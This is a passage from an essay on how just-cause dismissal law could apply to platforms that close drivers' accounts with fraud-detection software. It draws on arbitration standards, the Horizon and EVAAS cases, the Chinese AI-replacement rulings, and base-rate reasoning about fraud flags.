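### What to save when software decides

A French employer can look up the dismissal letter it sent. When software makes or drives a decision, much of what went into it may be gone by the time anyone objects, because databases overwrite old figures and engineers replace models. The platform therefore has to save this material on the day of the decision.

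The record should start with the inputs as they were at the time of the decision. If the driver's rating was 4.2 when the decision was made in April and is 4.6 in June, the June database won't show the rating that was used. The record also needs the exact version of the model and the threshold in force, since a score of 41 closes an account if the limit is 40 but not if it is 50. It must separately identify the contract term the driver broke and explain how the facts amount to a breach, because the threshold is not itself a term of the contract.

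The record should also show who looked at the case, what they saw, whether they spoke to the driver and whether they ever disagreed with the software. Uber lost in Amsterdam partly because it could not explain how its staff had influenced the outcome. Finally, the record should show who was entitled to close the account and who gave them that power. If a program closed it automatically, the record should name the person who approved that arrangement.

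*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) offers a test for whether all this is enough. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it may be relied on for, work through it again and challenge it. The record must also be true. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. The paper's worked cases are a dataset label, the release of an image and a change to a clinical trial registry, but the questions apply equally well to a closed account.

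A wrong decision can pass the test. In one of Brandes's invented records, a system flags a change to a clinical trial as important under a rule that covers only changes made after enrolment began. The record includes a start date later than the change, so anyone who applies the rule to the recorded dates can see the mistake, which a bare "flagged as important" would have hidden.

Requiring a form does not guarantee that anyone will fill it in properly. Brandes reduced a record to the minimum that a standard format check would accept, and it contained no claim, no rule and no way to appeal. Further checks can catch blank fields, but they cannot distinguish a specific answer from a stock phrase. No check on the record alone can detect a lie. Brandes rewrote another record to show a disagreement among reviewers as a unanimous vote, and it passed every check. Detecting that change requires a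 second log that the decision maker does not control.

Real records have similar weaknesses. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict content or accounts, and to send a version to a public database. Brandes examined 25 entries from 25 platforms. In 18 of them, the platform did not explain in the free text why the item broke the rule. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. At the other extreme, a platform removed a browser extension for requesting two permissions it did not use, and named them, so the developer could check the claim in a minute. A language model graded this small sample and Brandes checked it, and the people affected may have received fuller messages than the database holds. Still, the entries show that platforms can write very little in a field meant for their reasons.

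### Explanations produced afterwards

Suppose the platform saved only the driver's score of 41. The driver objects in June, and an engineer runs a program that estimates how much each input contributed to the score. The program attributes most of the score to the driver's many short trips, and the platform gives this as its reason.

Nobody at the platform had that reason in April. Programs that calculate which inputs mattered most require choices, such as which other drivers to compare this one with, and different choices can put different inputs at the top. If the platform makes those choices after reading the objection, it can pick whichever answer is easiest to defend. The model did use trip length in April, but the platform's freedom to choose makes it harder to argue that the engineer merely discovered the original reason.

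Even a correct answer identifies only a cause, since nobody decided in April that short trips were a good enough reason to end someone's access. The SEC was in much the same position in 1943. There may have been a good argument for its order, but the agency had not made the judgment that the argument depended on.

The case is simpler if the platform has updated its model since April. If June's model also scores the driver above 40, that shows the platform would close the account today, but not why it closed the account in April. An explanation written by a language model in June has the same defect, even if it is well written.

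An explanation produced after a dispute begins should sometimes still count. If the platform saved the inputs and the model, and chose its method of explanation before the dispute, running that method later resembles an employer giving lateness as the reason for a dismissal and supplying the dates afterward. It is safer to run the method before any dispute and save the result. Either way, someone still has to establish whether the explanation is true of the model.

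### A notice and its record

Here is how the platform might have written to the driver accused of collecting cancellation fees:

> We closed your account on 2 April. On the evenings of 3, 9, 12, 17, 24 and 30 March you accepted a trip, did not drive towards the passenger, and collected the fee when the passenger cancelled. Section 7 of our terms forbids this. We attach the trip numbers and location records. We warned you on 10 and 18 March, and you did it twice more after the second warning. Our software flagged the account. A member of our fraud team then read the six trip records and both warnings and decided to close it. She did not check whether someone else was using your account. Until 2 May, you can ask an independent reviewer to look at any of this.

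The record behind it, arranged by Brandes's ten questions, might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who alleged what? | Fraud model, version 3.8, flagged the account on 31 March for dishonest cancellation fees. Score 41, review threshold 40. |
| Why did it need a decision? | Drivers may keep the fee if a passenger fails to turn up, so someone had to read the trips. |
| What material did the decision maker use? | Six trip logs, location data, two warnings with delivery receipts, and every input to the score as it stood on 31 March. |
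| Who decided? | Reviewer 114, fraud team. The head of operations gave her authority to close accounts or leave them open. |
| Which rule, and how did it apply? | Section 7. The car did not move towards the passenger on any of the six trips. Two came after the second warning, so she saw no point in a third. |
| What is the result, and for how long? | Account closed in all cities from 2 April, with no end date. |
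| What does the decision not establish? | Who was driving, or whether anyone committed a crime. |
| What must stay true? | The location data is accurate and both warnings reached the driver. |
| Can someone repeat it? | The score, yes, from the saved model and inputs. The reviewer's judgment about the penalty, no. |
| Where can the driver challenge it? | With the independent reviewer, until 2 May, on the facts, the rule or the penalty. |

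The driver replies that a cousin was using the account on all six evenings. Nobody had checked, so the platform looks at its login records. They support the driver, but they also show that the cousin drove on three evenings in January, and the terms forbid sharing an account. Like McKennon, the driver has revealed a breach while contesting a decision made for a different reason.

In France, the platform could not use the sharing to defend the April closure, because the notice did not mention it. Under the German approach it probably could, since the sharing had already happened. The British and American approaches seem to suit this case best. Under them, the closure is still wrong if the platform should have checked who was driving, but the driver gets a smaller remedy. Following McKennon, the driver would recover earnings from 2 April only until the day the platform found the January logins,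 if the platform could show that it actually closes accounts for three evenings of sharing. To keep the driver off the app after that, the platform would have to send a new notice.

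## Deciding which reasons are good enough

A notice can give the date, the trip and the rule and still rest on a bad reason. If Uber's terms banned green cars, Uber could remove a driver for owning one and send a precise and truthful notice. Someone has to decide which proven facts are serious enough to justify taking away a person's work and which the platform should ignore.

### Accepted and forbidden reasons

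Dismissal laws mostly accept the three kinds of reason in Convention 158. Conduct is what the worker did, such as stealing from a customer. Capacity is whether the worker can do the job, and a driver with failing eyesight may lose that ability through no fault of their own. Operational need concerns the business, as when a firm closes a depot and needs fewer drivers, however good they are. The Montana Department of Labor and Industry's *Just Cause*, a set of training slides, gives a similar list for American arbitration.

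The right procedure depends on the kind of reason. A warning gives a driver who cheats a chance to stop, but it can't help a driver whose eyesight is failing, so the employer would do better to look for other work that person can do. When a depot closes, the workers want to know why the firm dismissed them and kept their colleagues. A platform that records only "high fraud risk" hasn't settled which kind of reason it is relying on. Fraud a driver has committed is conduct, but a prediction that the driver will probably commit fraud isn't about anything they have done, so the platform would have to defend it as a business need to reduce losses.

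Some reasons are never acceptable. Convention 158 rules out union membership, race, sex, pregnancy and taking part in a complaint against the employer, among others. PERI calls for American just-cause laws to protect workers who refuse unsafe work. A forbidden reason stays forbidden even if the employer proves that it is accurate. For example, an employer may not dismiss a pregnant worker on the grounds that she will take leave, even though she probably will.

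Under union contracts, people rarely argue about whether a type of conduct can justify discipline. Dunsford (1989), in *Arbitral Discretion*, says most arbitrators would have trouble remembering such a case, partly because work rules settle the matter in advance. Disputes are usually about whether the worker did it and whether the penalty fits. Software could change that, because a model may use hundreds of inputs that nobody proposed as work rules and that managers might be embarrassed to write down as rules.

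### Daugherty's seven questions

The best-known attempt to turn just cause into a checklist came from Carroll Daugherty, a labour economist who worked as an arbitrator. He attached it to his award in a dispute at the Enterprise Wire Company. Daugherty (1966), in *Test Applicable For Learning Whether Employer Had Just And Proper Cause*, asks seven questions, which come to this:

1. Did the employer warn the worker what the conduct could lead to?
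2. Was the rule reasonably related to running the business safely and efficiently, and to what the employer could properly expect of the worker?
3. Before punishing the worker, did the employer try to find out whether the worker had broken the rule?
4. Was that investigation fair and objective?
5. Did it produce substantial evidence of guilt?
6. Has the employer applied its rules and penalties evenly to everyone?
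7. Was the penalty reasonable, given the offence and the worker's record?

One "no" normally means the employer lacked just cause. Daugherty allowed some exceptions. For example, an employer doesn't need to warn workers that they can be fired for theft or turning up drunk. If a "no" is weak and the other answers are strong, the arbitrator may reduce the penalty, for example by reinstating the worker without back pay.

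Unions put the list in their training materials and sometimes in their contracts, but many arbitrators disliked it. Dunsford, a past president of their national academy, complained that three of the seven questions are about the employer's investigation, and that arbitrators disagree about whether a poor investigation should undo a justified dismissal. He traced this emphasis to Daugherty's work on a railway disputes board. Unlike most arbitrators, who hear the evidence afresh, Daugherty heard no witnesses there and could only review the file the employer had put together.

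That is a good objection to using the list in a factory dispute, but it may be a reason to use it for platforms. Someone who reviews account closures will often have only the platform's file, much as Daugherty did.

The union lawyer Robert Schwartz argues in Labor Notes that Daugherty's list omits progressive discipline, the practice of starting with a mild penalty and increasing it only if the worker doesn't improve. He says it also omits mitigating facts, such as poor training or provocation. He is right about progressive discipline, but the second criticism goes too far. In his notes, Daugherty tells the employer to look for a possible justification, and his last question covers the worker's record.

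Arbitrators also use the list unevenly. *The conventional wisdom of discharge arbitration outcomes and remedies* (Bognanno, Booth and colleagues, 2014) examined 1,432 dismissal awards from Minnesota between 1982 and 2005. Arbitrators worked through Daugherty's questions in 135 of them, or 9.4%, and only 24 of the 74 arbitrators did so at all. Using the list made no significant difference to who won. Arbitrators upheld 57% of the dismissals when they used it and 52% across the whole sample. Results did depend partly on which arbitrator heard the case.

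Dilts and Moore (2009), in *Do Arbitrators Use Just Cause Standards in Deciding Discharge and Discipline Cases?*, report evidence that seems to point the opposite way. They ran a pattern-finding program on 256 published awards and concluded that arbitrators had applied some or all of Daugherty's standards in the vast majority. Both findings can be true, because an arbitrator can ask whether a penalty was too harsh without having heard of Daugherty. But published awards may not be typical, and "some or all" is an easy test to meet.

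The National Academy of Arbitrators summarises two shorter tests that lawyers proposed in reply to Dunsford. Cohen would ask whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the employee's conduct warranted dismissal. Mignin would ask only whether the employer had a good-faith business reason. A platform could pass Mignin's test with almost any model that reduces fraud losses, even one that uses the colour of the car. Cohen's test is vaguer, but it is a better starting point for AI decisions because it focuses on what the driver did.

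### Whether the penalty fits

Daugherty's own cases show how much earlier warnings can matter. In *Grief Bros. Cooperage Corp.* (1964), which Dunsford recounts, a machine operator tapped metal lids onto fibre drums with a wooden mallet. He had already received several oral warnings and two suspensions when a foreman saw that he had damaged two lids, watched him kick a drum and fired him on the spot. Daugherty accepted that this record would otherwise have justified dismissal, but he reinstated the man without back pay because nobody had investigated first. The operator had been out of work for about four months, so his dismissal in effect became a suspension of that length.

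Some workers sign a last-chance agreement, under which another offence will normally end the job. Arbitrators in the Minnesota sample upheld 72% of dismissals under these agreements. An app's warning should likewise reach the driver and say what will happen next time. Daugherty required the employer to have communicated its rules and penalties. A clause deep in the terms of service would be a weak basis for closing an account over anything less obviously wrong than theft.

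Dunsford also describes two disputes over proportion at the paper company S.D. Warren. Employees had broken a rule against possessing, using or selling drugs at the mill. The company's contract required proper cause for dismissal, but it also had work rules, negotiated with the union, that listed this offence among the "causes for discharge". Each arbitrator found the contract ambiguous, decided that the penalty still had to fit the circumstances, and replaced dismissal with suspension. In 1988 a federal appeals court overturned both awards because it thought the contract plainly gave the company the right to dismiss.

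Dunsford thought the court should not have corrected the arbitrators' reading. Whoever was right, the rulings suggest how a platform could easily avoid review of whether its penalties are proportionate. It writes its own terms, usually without a union, and could list every breach from fraud to a dirty back seat as grounds for closing an account. A just-cause rule for platforms should therefore prevent the terms from removing the reviewer's power to consider the penalty.

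Dell'Omo and Jones (1990) describe evenhandedness as a cornerstone of fair treatment in arbitration. Software can apply one threshold to everyone and still treat the same conduct differently. Suppose two drivers each take two cancellation fees dishonestly. The model scores the first at 38 and the second at 44, because the second lives in an area where more drivers have cheated. If the platform closes accounts that score above 40, it punishes only the second driver. Daugherty held that when workers have committed the same offence, only their records can justify punishing them differently, and a driver's address is not part of their record.

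A new threshold can also be unfair. If the platform lowers the limit from 50 to 40, it starts punishing conduct it tolerated the day before. Daugherty let employers tighten lax enforcement, but only if they told everyone first.

Mitigating facts are harder for software because they are often missing from its data. Location records may show that a driver never moved towards the passenger, but not that the passenger had just threatened the driver by phone. *A study of reversal determinants in discipline and discharge arbitration awards* (1996) lists mitigating circumstances among the five main causes of overturned discipline, along with weak evidence and uneven treatment. Long service, a traditional mitigating circumstance, may help less than workers hope. Bognanno and colleagues found no significant advantage for workers with twenty years or more, although they couldn't fully account for differences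 in the workers' records.

### When software can do the job

In April 2026 a court in Hangzhou, China, published a ruling in favor of a dismissed worker. According to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), the worker, surnamed Zhou, earned 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,640) as a quality supervisor at an AI company, checking that language models gave accurate and lawful answers. When language models took over his tasks, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company dismissed him, citing restructuring and reduced staffing needs.

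Article 40(3) of China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in the "objective circumstances" behind it makes it impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms (Taylor Wessing, 2026). Such a change is usually something like a merger or relocation, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that replacing Zhou with AI did not qualify. The company had not shown that the contract had become impossible to perform, and a job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the court ordered the company to pay more than 260,000 yuan.

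Other Chinese decisions use similar reasoning. An arbitration panel in Beijing ruled for a man who had collected map data, finding that his employer had adopted AI voluntarily to stay competitive. *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (Pak, 2026) describes this as a business choice, not an uncontrollable event. In Guangzhou, a graphic designer who had received 41,000 yuan in severance won another 35,000. The judge said employers should offer another post or training before ending the contract, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026).

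Automating a job is still legal in China. A court statement in The Star's *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (2026) says employers may upgrade their technology but should protect workers' rights. If Zhou's employer had offered him comparable work at similar pay, it would have had a much better case. The rulings may also help fewer people than the publicity suggests. Eli Friedman, a labour scholar at Cornell, told Michigan Public that the Chinese state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously.

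Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal* notes that French law, by contrast, lists technological change as an economic ground for dismissal. The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, because a French employer must first try to retrain the worker or find them another post. PERI recommends a stricter rule for the United States, under which redundancy caused by AI would not be an adequate ground for a layoff.

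The Chinese reasoning also bears on decisions that software makes. Suppose a platform installs a new fraud model, which flags hundreds of drivers whom the old one passed, though their behavior hasn't changed. Because the platform chose to change models, the upgrade can't be its reason for closing their accounts. The platform would have to show that the new model detected misconduct the old one missed.

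An employer with a good reason to cut jobs must still choose which employees to dismiss. In 2021 a Portuguese airline used an algorithm to select employees for redundancy. HR Future's *Automated dismissals and AI* (2025) says the criteria included absence, seniority, qualifications and cost. The airline disclosed its criteria and their weights, but the Lisbon Court of Appeal found this disclosure too "generic and abstract". The worker could not tell how the airline had arrived at the classification of 11 that put him on the redundancy list.

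This goes further than the Amsterdam court, which asked Uber for the factors and their weights only at an aggregate level. To satisfy the Lisbon judges, an employer would probably need to show how a worker's points add up to 11, including how many were for eight days' absence and how many for six years' service. The worker could then object that three of the eight days were approved leave. The criteria must also relate to the firm's reason for cutting jobs. If it is closing a route because demand has fallen, it should be able to explain why absence matters.

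### Reasons drawn from other people

Suppose 100 drivers are waiting in an airport queue. The platform's records show that 90 of them faked their location to jump ahead, but a fault has erased the data identifying which 90. The platform closes all 100 accounts. Each closure is 90% likely to be correct, well above "more likely than not".

Most people would still object. The platform has no evidence that distinguishes the ten honest drivers from the others, and the only allegation an honest driver can answer is that they were in the queue. They also gained nothing by being honest, because they would have lost the account either way.

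*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of correctness, which helps describe what went wrong. Let *x* be the recorded facts about a person, *p(x)* the probability that someone with those facts cheated, and *τ* the threshold above which the decision maker acts. A decision to act is "epistemically correct" if the true *p(x)* is greater than *τ*. It is "normatively correct" only if this person cheated. With *p(x)* at 0.9 and *τ* at 0.8, all 100 closures are epistemically correct and ten are normatively wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues think an honest person should be able to overturn such a decision, but needs evidence to do so.

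A real model uses more information than a place in a queue, but it may still exclude a driver largely because similar drivers did badly. A common objection is that this fails to treat the driver as an individual. Participants in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), a study of how people judge algorithmic decisions, raised this objection. One, considering a man denied a promotion by a computer, called comparisons with other people "random stats, not reasons for why you'd make a decision". Some participants were more comfortable with predictions from a person's own past, and one agreed with refusing a loan to an applicant who already had debts.

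Another objection is about control. Dunsford quotes a definition by the arbitrators Abrams and Nolan, under which workers are entitled to keep their jobs if they attend regularly, obey the rules, work to a reasonable standard and don't harm the business. Workers can do something about all four, but not about how their neighbours behave. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. As Huang and Grote describe it, people need to be able to navigate society's rules to reach their goals, and to contest decisions that go against them. Being told that "drivers like you tend to cheat" doesn't help a driver do either.

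Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* that the duty falls instead on decision makers, who owe people proper consideration and can breach this duty by using an opaque system. A manager who can't tell whether a score reflects a driver's trips or postcode can't properly consider whether the score is a good reason for a decision.

The main reply is that every assessment of an individual involves some generalisation, a view for which *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. An employer who dismisses a thief assumes that people who steal once may steal again. A tribunal that accepts location records assumes that such records are usually right. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Binns, 2017) makes the related point that if failing to treat people as individuals is always wrong, then algorithmic decision systems are wrong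 by design. That would rule out many useful systems.

Human generalisations are also often worse than statistical ones. Psychologists have compared expert judgment with simple statistical formulas for decades and mostly found the formulas at least as accurate. If a tribunal rejects a model's score, a manager may decide instead on a hunch about the same neighbourhood, and nobody will be able to measure how often the hunch is wrong.

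This reply shows that generalising isn't always wrong, but it doesn't show that every accurate generalisation is a good reason to dismiss someone. The assumption about location records helps to establish what this driver did on 9 March, and the assumption about thieves applies only after someone has proved a theft. A neighbourhood's fraud rate can't prove what a driver did, and using it doesn't require proof that the driver did anything.

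Anyone who judges a person by a group's rate must also choose which group to use. Perhaps 40% of drivers who take mostly short trips cheat, but only 1% of drivers with five clean years do. A driver who belongs to both groups has no single correct "rate for people like you". Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) applies it to statistical tests of fairness, and argues that no such test can establish whether an algorithm treated an individual unfairly because of their group.

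*No right to an explanation* argues that people mostly have no right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. According to Huang and Grote, such critics worry about a double standard, since institutions seldom explain their ordinary decisions so fully. The worry is fair for American at-will employers, who don't have to give a reason for firing someone. It is much weaker under just cause, where a human manager already has to show what the worker did.

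Lending is different because a bank is predicting whether an applicant will repay, not accusing them of anything. It can only do that by generalising, so banning statistical reasons would leave it to guess. But it could still rely on the applicant's own income and debts before considering whether their neighbours repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues give a high default rate in the applicant's neighbourhood as an example of a reason someone might contest.

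### Writing the standards down

If some inputs are acceptable and others aren't, a decision maker might try to list the rules in advance. In 2021, the computer scientists Henin and Le Métayer built a formal version of this idea, in which people contest and justify decisions by appealing to norms, the standards a decision ought to meet. Their interactive tool, Algocate, generates evidence for and against a given decision, according to Freiesleben and colleagues.

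In the driver's case, one norm might be that repeatedly taking cancellation fees dishonestly justifies closing the account. Another might be that a driver is not responsible for trips someone else took without permission. The location records support closure under the first norm, but the login records count against it under the second if they show that a stranger had stolen the password. To reach an answer, the system must rank innocence above the number of bad trips. No one needs to know how the fraud model works internally, because the platform only has to state which facts it relies on and which norm makes them relevant.

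Freiesleben and colleagues think the idea is sound but hard to put into practice, because someone has to specify every norm in logical form and rank the strength of every argument. Dunsford had a similar worry about checklists for arbitrators. He thought unions and employers had chosen a broad phrase like "just cause" because they couldn't foresee every case, and that detailed tests would take away the judgment they wanted. A list would probably miss a case like the threatened driver's.

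Freiesleben and colleagues instead hold decision makers to the standards they already claim to follow. They would reverse a decision if the data were wrong, if equally well-supported models gave different answers, or if the model had left out evidence that would overturn its answer. This is easier to apply, but it doesn't challenge bad standards. A platform that openly excluded people by postcode would be following its own rules. A just cause standard also has to test whether the rule itself is reasonable, as Daugherty did.

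A workable compromise is to write down which kinds of facts may count and leave the weighing to a person. The ranking of norms then has to cover only clear conflicts, such as when a protected reason conflicts with a business one.

### Six inputs for one driver

Here is how that might work for a model that helps decide whether to close the account of the driver accused of taking cancellation fees.

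| Input | Verdict | Test that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Location records for the six trips | Acceptable | Do they help to show what this driver did, under a rule the driver knew? Yes. |
| Two earlier warnings | Acceptable for choosing the penalty, unacceptable as proof | Do they show what happened on the later trips? No, but they show that the driver knew the consequences. |
| An unusually high cancellation rate | Doubtful | Could an honest driver easily have the same figure? Yes, if they work where passengers often fail to turn up. |
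| A low average passenger rating | Doubtful | Can the driver find out what lowered it, and answer? Usually not. |
| The fraud rate among drivers in the same neighbourhood | Unacceptable | Would the figure be much different if this driver had behaved differently? No. |
| Trips the driver refused as unsafe | Unacceptable | Should the driver be free to do this without risking the account? Yes, even if it predicts fraud. |

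The entry for warnings follows Daugherty, who said an employer may never use past offences to decide whether a worker committed the latest one. Many fraud models would break this rule, because past offences are a natural input to a score. The platform could keep them out of the model and show them to the reviewer only after the reviewer had decided what happened on the six trips.

The doubtful inputs are more useful for deciding what to investigate than as reasons. If a driver has a high cancellation rate, it makes sense for the platform to read the trip logs, and if the logs show that the driver never moved, the platform can rely on the logs. A low rating might reflect dangerous driving, but also the driver's accent or the price of the trip. If passengers have complained about speeding, the platform should cite the complaints, with dates.

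If staff check only the trip logs of drivers from certain neighbourhoods, equally guilty drivers elsewhere keep their accounts, and the platform fails Daugherty's question about evenness. This is true even if nobody loses an account without proof and the checks go where the platform expects to find the most fraud. The model also learns from the cases staff find, so those neighbourhoods will look worse each year. Random checks on drivers from everywhere would help show whether a neighbourhood really has more fraud or has only been checked more.

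## Testing the evidence behind the reason

Location records can prove that a driver never moved towards a passenger, but only if the records are accurate and nothing else explains them. Dismissal law deals with this partly by looking at what the employer did before deciding to dismiss.

### What the employer must do first

British Home Stores dismissed a shop worker named Burchell because it suspected her of joining colleagues in dishonest staff purchases. In *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), the Employment Appeal Tribunal set out what tribunals should look for in misconduct cases. The employer must have believed the worker was guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief, and investigated as much as was reasonable in the circumstances by the time it formed that belief.

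An employer that investigates properly but reaches the wrong conclusion can fairly dismiss an innocent person, because the test doesn't cover whether the worker actually did it. That is hard on the worker, but shop managers can't compel witnesses or search homes, so they often couldn't meet a duty to be right. The leniency makes sense only if the investigation is genuine. Tribunals expect a more thorough investigation when the accusation could end a career, and a less thorough one when the worker has confessed.

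American public employees have a right to be heard before they are dismissed. James Loudermill, a security guard for the Cleveland Board of Education, had stated on his application form that he had no felony convictions. In 1980 the board found that he had been convicted of grand larceny in 1968 and dismissed him by letter for dishonesty, without asking him about the conviction. Loudermill said he had thought the offence was only a misdemeanour.

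In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a public employee with a protected job must receive notice of the charges, an explanation of the employer's evidence, and a chance to answer before being dismissed. This hearing can be short if a full one follows, because its purpose is to catch obvious mistakes. The justices added that a hearing can matter even when the facts are clear. Loudermill, for example, could not deny the felony conviction he had left off his job application, but he could have argued that he had misunderstood the form and had not lied.

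A platform could do all this by text message. It might write, "Here are six trips on which you took the cancellation fee, with the location records. We plan to close your account on Friday. What happened?" The driver whose cousin had been using the account would say so, and the platform would check its login records before closing the account instead of a month afterwards. The justices suggested that an employer worried about keeping someone at work in the meantime could suspend them with pay. A platform could similarly hold back the cancellation fees while it checks.

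Burchell's test is harder to apply when the accusation comes from software. A program has no beliefs, so a tribunal would have to consider what the person who signed off believed, or whoever set the threshold if nobody did. That person may sincerely believe the driver is guilty because the score was high. Whether the belief is reasonable depends on how reliable the score is, which that person may not know.

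### A score nobody could check

The Houston school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results had improved. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software called EVAAS and kept its methods secret. The district wanted to remove most of the teachers it rated ineffective. Teachers received their scores and some general information about the method, but they couldn't recalculate the scores, and the district didn't check them.

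In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. Teachers with protected jobs were entitled to enough detail to show that a score was wrong, and a typing mistake or a software bug could cause such an error. The district had also acknowledged that it could not correct one score on its own. Each score depended on the others, so changing one meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

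The judge rejected a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, because the Constitution allows public employers to use fairly imprecise measures. He also did not think SAS should have to reveal its trade secrets. He reasoned that if a public employer's secret formula leaves people no way to challenge their dismissal, the remedy is to end the policy. Later that year the district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

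The judge's reasoning is also a good answer to Uber's trade-secrets argument. The ruling has limited force, though. It came from one trial judge and concerned public employees, and the case settled before anyone established whether any teacher's score was wrong.

### The presumption that computers work

Self-employed subpostmasters run many of the Post Office's branches in Britain. From 1999 the Post Office kept their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible and often prosecuted. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 people were convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence.

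English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office argued for dropping this requirement and then began its Horizon prosecutions in the year the change took effect.

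The presumption was hard for subpostmasters to rebut in practice. Once a defendant produces some evidence of a fault, the prosecution has to prove that the system worked, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs. Subpostmasters could usually offer only a shortfall they couldn't explain, which theft could also have caused.

Civil courts could be just as harsh. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, repeatedly rang the helpline about shortfalls, and the Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He had no lawyer when the case reached the High Court. In 2007 the judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. He lost, and a bill of £321,000 for the Post Office's legal costs bankrupted him. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs capable of causing such shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts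 remotely. In May 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing the convictions in the criminal cases.

The presumption has outlasted them, though the UK government asked for views on it in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (January 2025). In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed replacing it. Under her amendment, if someone reasonably challenged computer evidence, the court could admit that evidence only once reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), she withdrew the amendment after talks with a minister who apparently preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. The bill became law in May without the amendment.

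Those rules may not be able to do this. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) contain no item on computer evidence. On a related matter, the members agreed that their rules cannot determine when expert evidence is admissible, because that is a question for the common law, and the presumption is also common law. In September 2026 the UK government still listed its consultation simply as closed, and the presumption appears to remain in force. Computer Weekly notes that courts have also applied it in civil cases.

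The practical case for keeping the presumption that computers work properly is that computer records turn up in nearly every trial, and proving that each phone and till worked would waste a great deal of time. But Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the Lords that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and that criminal courts in both countries still function. Chakrabarti's proposal would have been even less of a burden, since it applied only to evidence that someone had reason to dispute.

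Restoring the old rule alone would achieve less than its supporters hope. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working. The Post Office could have found an employee to testify that Horizon was working, and that employee would probably have believed it.

A rule for platforms should require something more specific. If a driver disputes a location record, it could require the platform to disclose known faults in that version of the app, other drivers' complaints about the same problem, and a list of who can alter the records. The complaints are particularly important because the Post Office told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble, and none of them could see the other cases.

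Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how people are supposed to contest a glitch without proper access to the system that produced it. Parallel Parliament records no answer from the minister at that point. The question is still relevant to the Post Office, which is opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran on floppy disks.

### What a flag proves

A wrong balance in Horizon, an accounting system, meant that something had broken, but a fraud detector flags innocent people even when it works as designed. Probable Futures, a group of academics who responded to the government's consultation, want prosecutors to acknowledge that the errors of probabilistic technology are important evidence for the defence.

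Suppose 1% of a platform's 10,000 drivers commit fraud. The platform's detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 293 drivers, and 95 of them are guilty. A flag on its own therefore means about a 32% chance of guilt, well short of "more likely than not".

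The 95% is the chance that the detector flags a guilty driver. This result surprises people because they read the 95% as the chance that a flagged driver is guilty. Innocent drivers outnumber guilty ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones. The platform could also truthfully say that the detector is right about 98% of drivers, but a program that never flagged anybody would be right about 99%.

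Under Burchell, a staff member who knows the 32% figure and has seen only the flag can suspect the driver but can't reasonably believe the driver is guilty. A staff member who doesn't know the figure might believe the driver is guilty, but any reasonable investigation should include finding out how often the detector is wrong.

The chance that a flagged driver is guilty depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 5% of drivers cheat, the same detector flags 475 guilty drivers and 190 innocent ones, so 71% of flagged drivers are guilty. If only one driver in a thousand cheats, the share falls below 5%. A platform therefore can't know how likely a flagged driver is to be guilty without an independent estimate of its fraud rate, for example from random checks. It also can't use a figure from a city where fraud is more common.

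To get from 32% to more than half, the platform needs further evidence. Among flagged drivers, the odds of guilt are 95 to 198. The platform multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, which is how many times more often the evidence turns up when a driver is guilty than when a driver is innocent:

new odds of guilt = (95 ÷ 198) × likelihood ratio

The new odds are better than even when the ratio exceeds 198 ÷ 95, or about 2.08. The extra evidence must therefore be just over twice as likely if the driver is guilty as if the driver is innocent.

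Suppose staff read the trip logs and find that the car stayed still while the passenger waited. If this is true of 60% of guilty drivers and 20% of innocent ones, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the chance of guilt rises to 59%. A platform that wanted to be 90% sure before closing an account would need a ratio of nearly 19. Several such trips might provide that, if the driver was asked about them and couldn't explain any.

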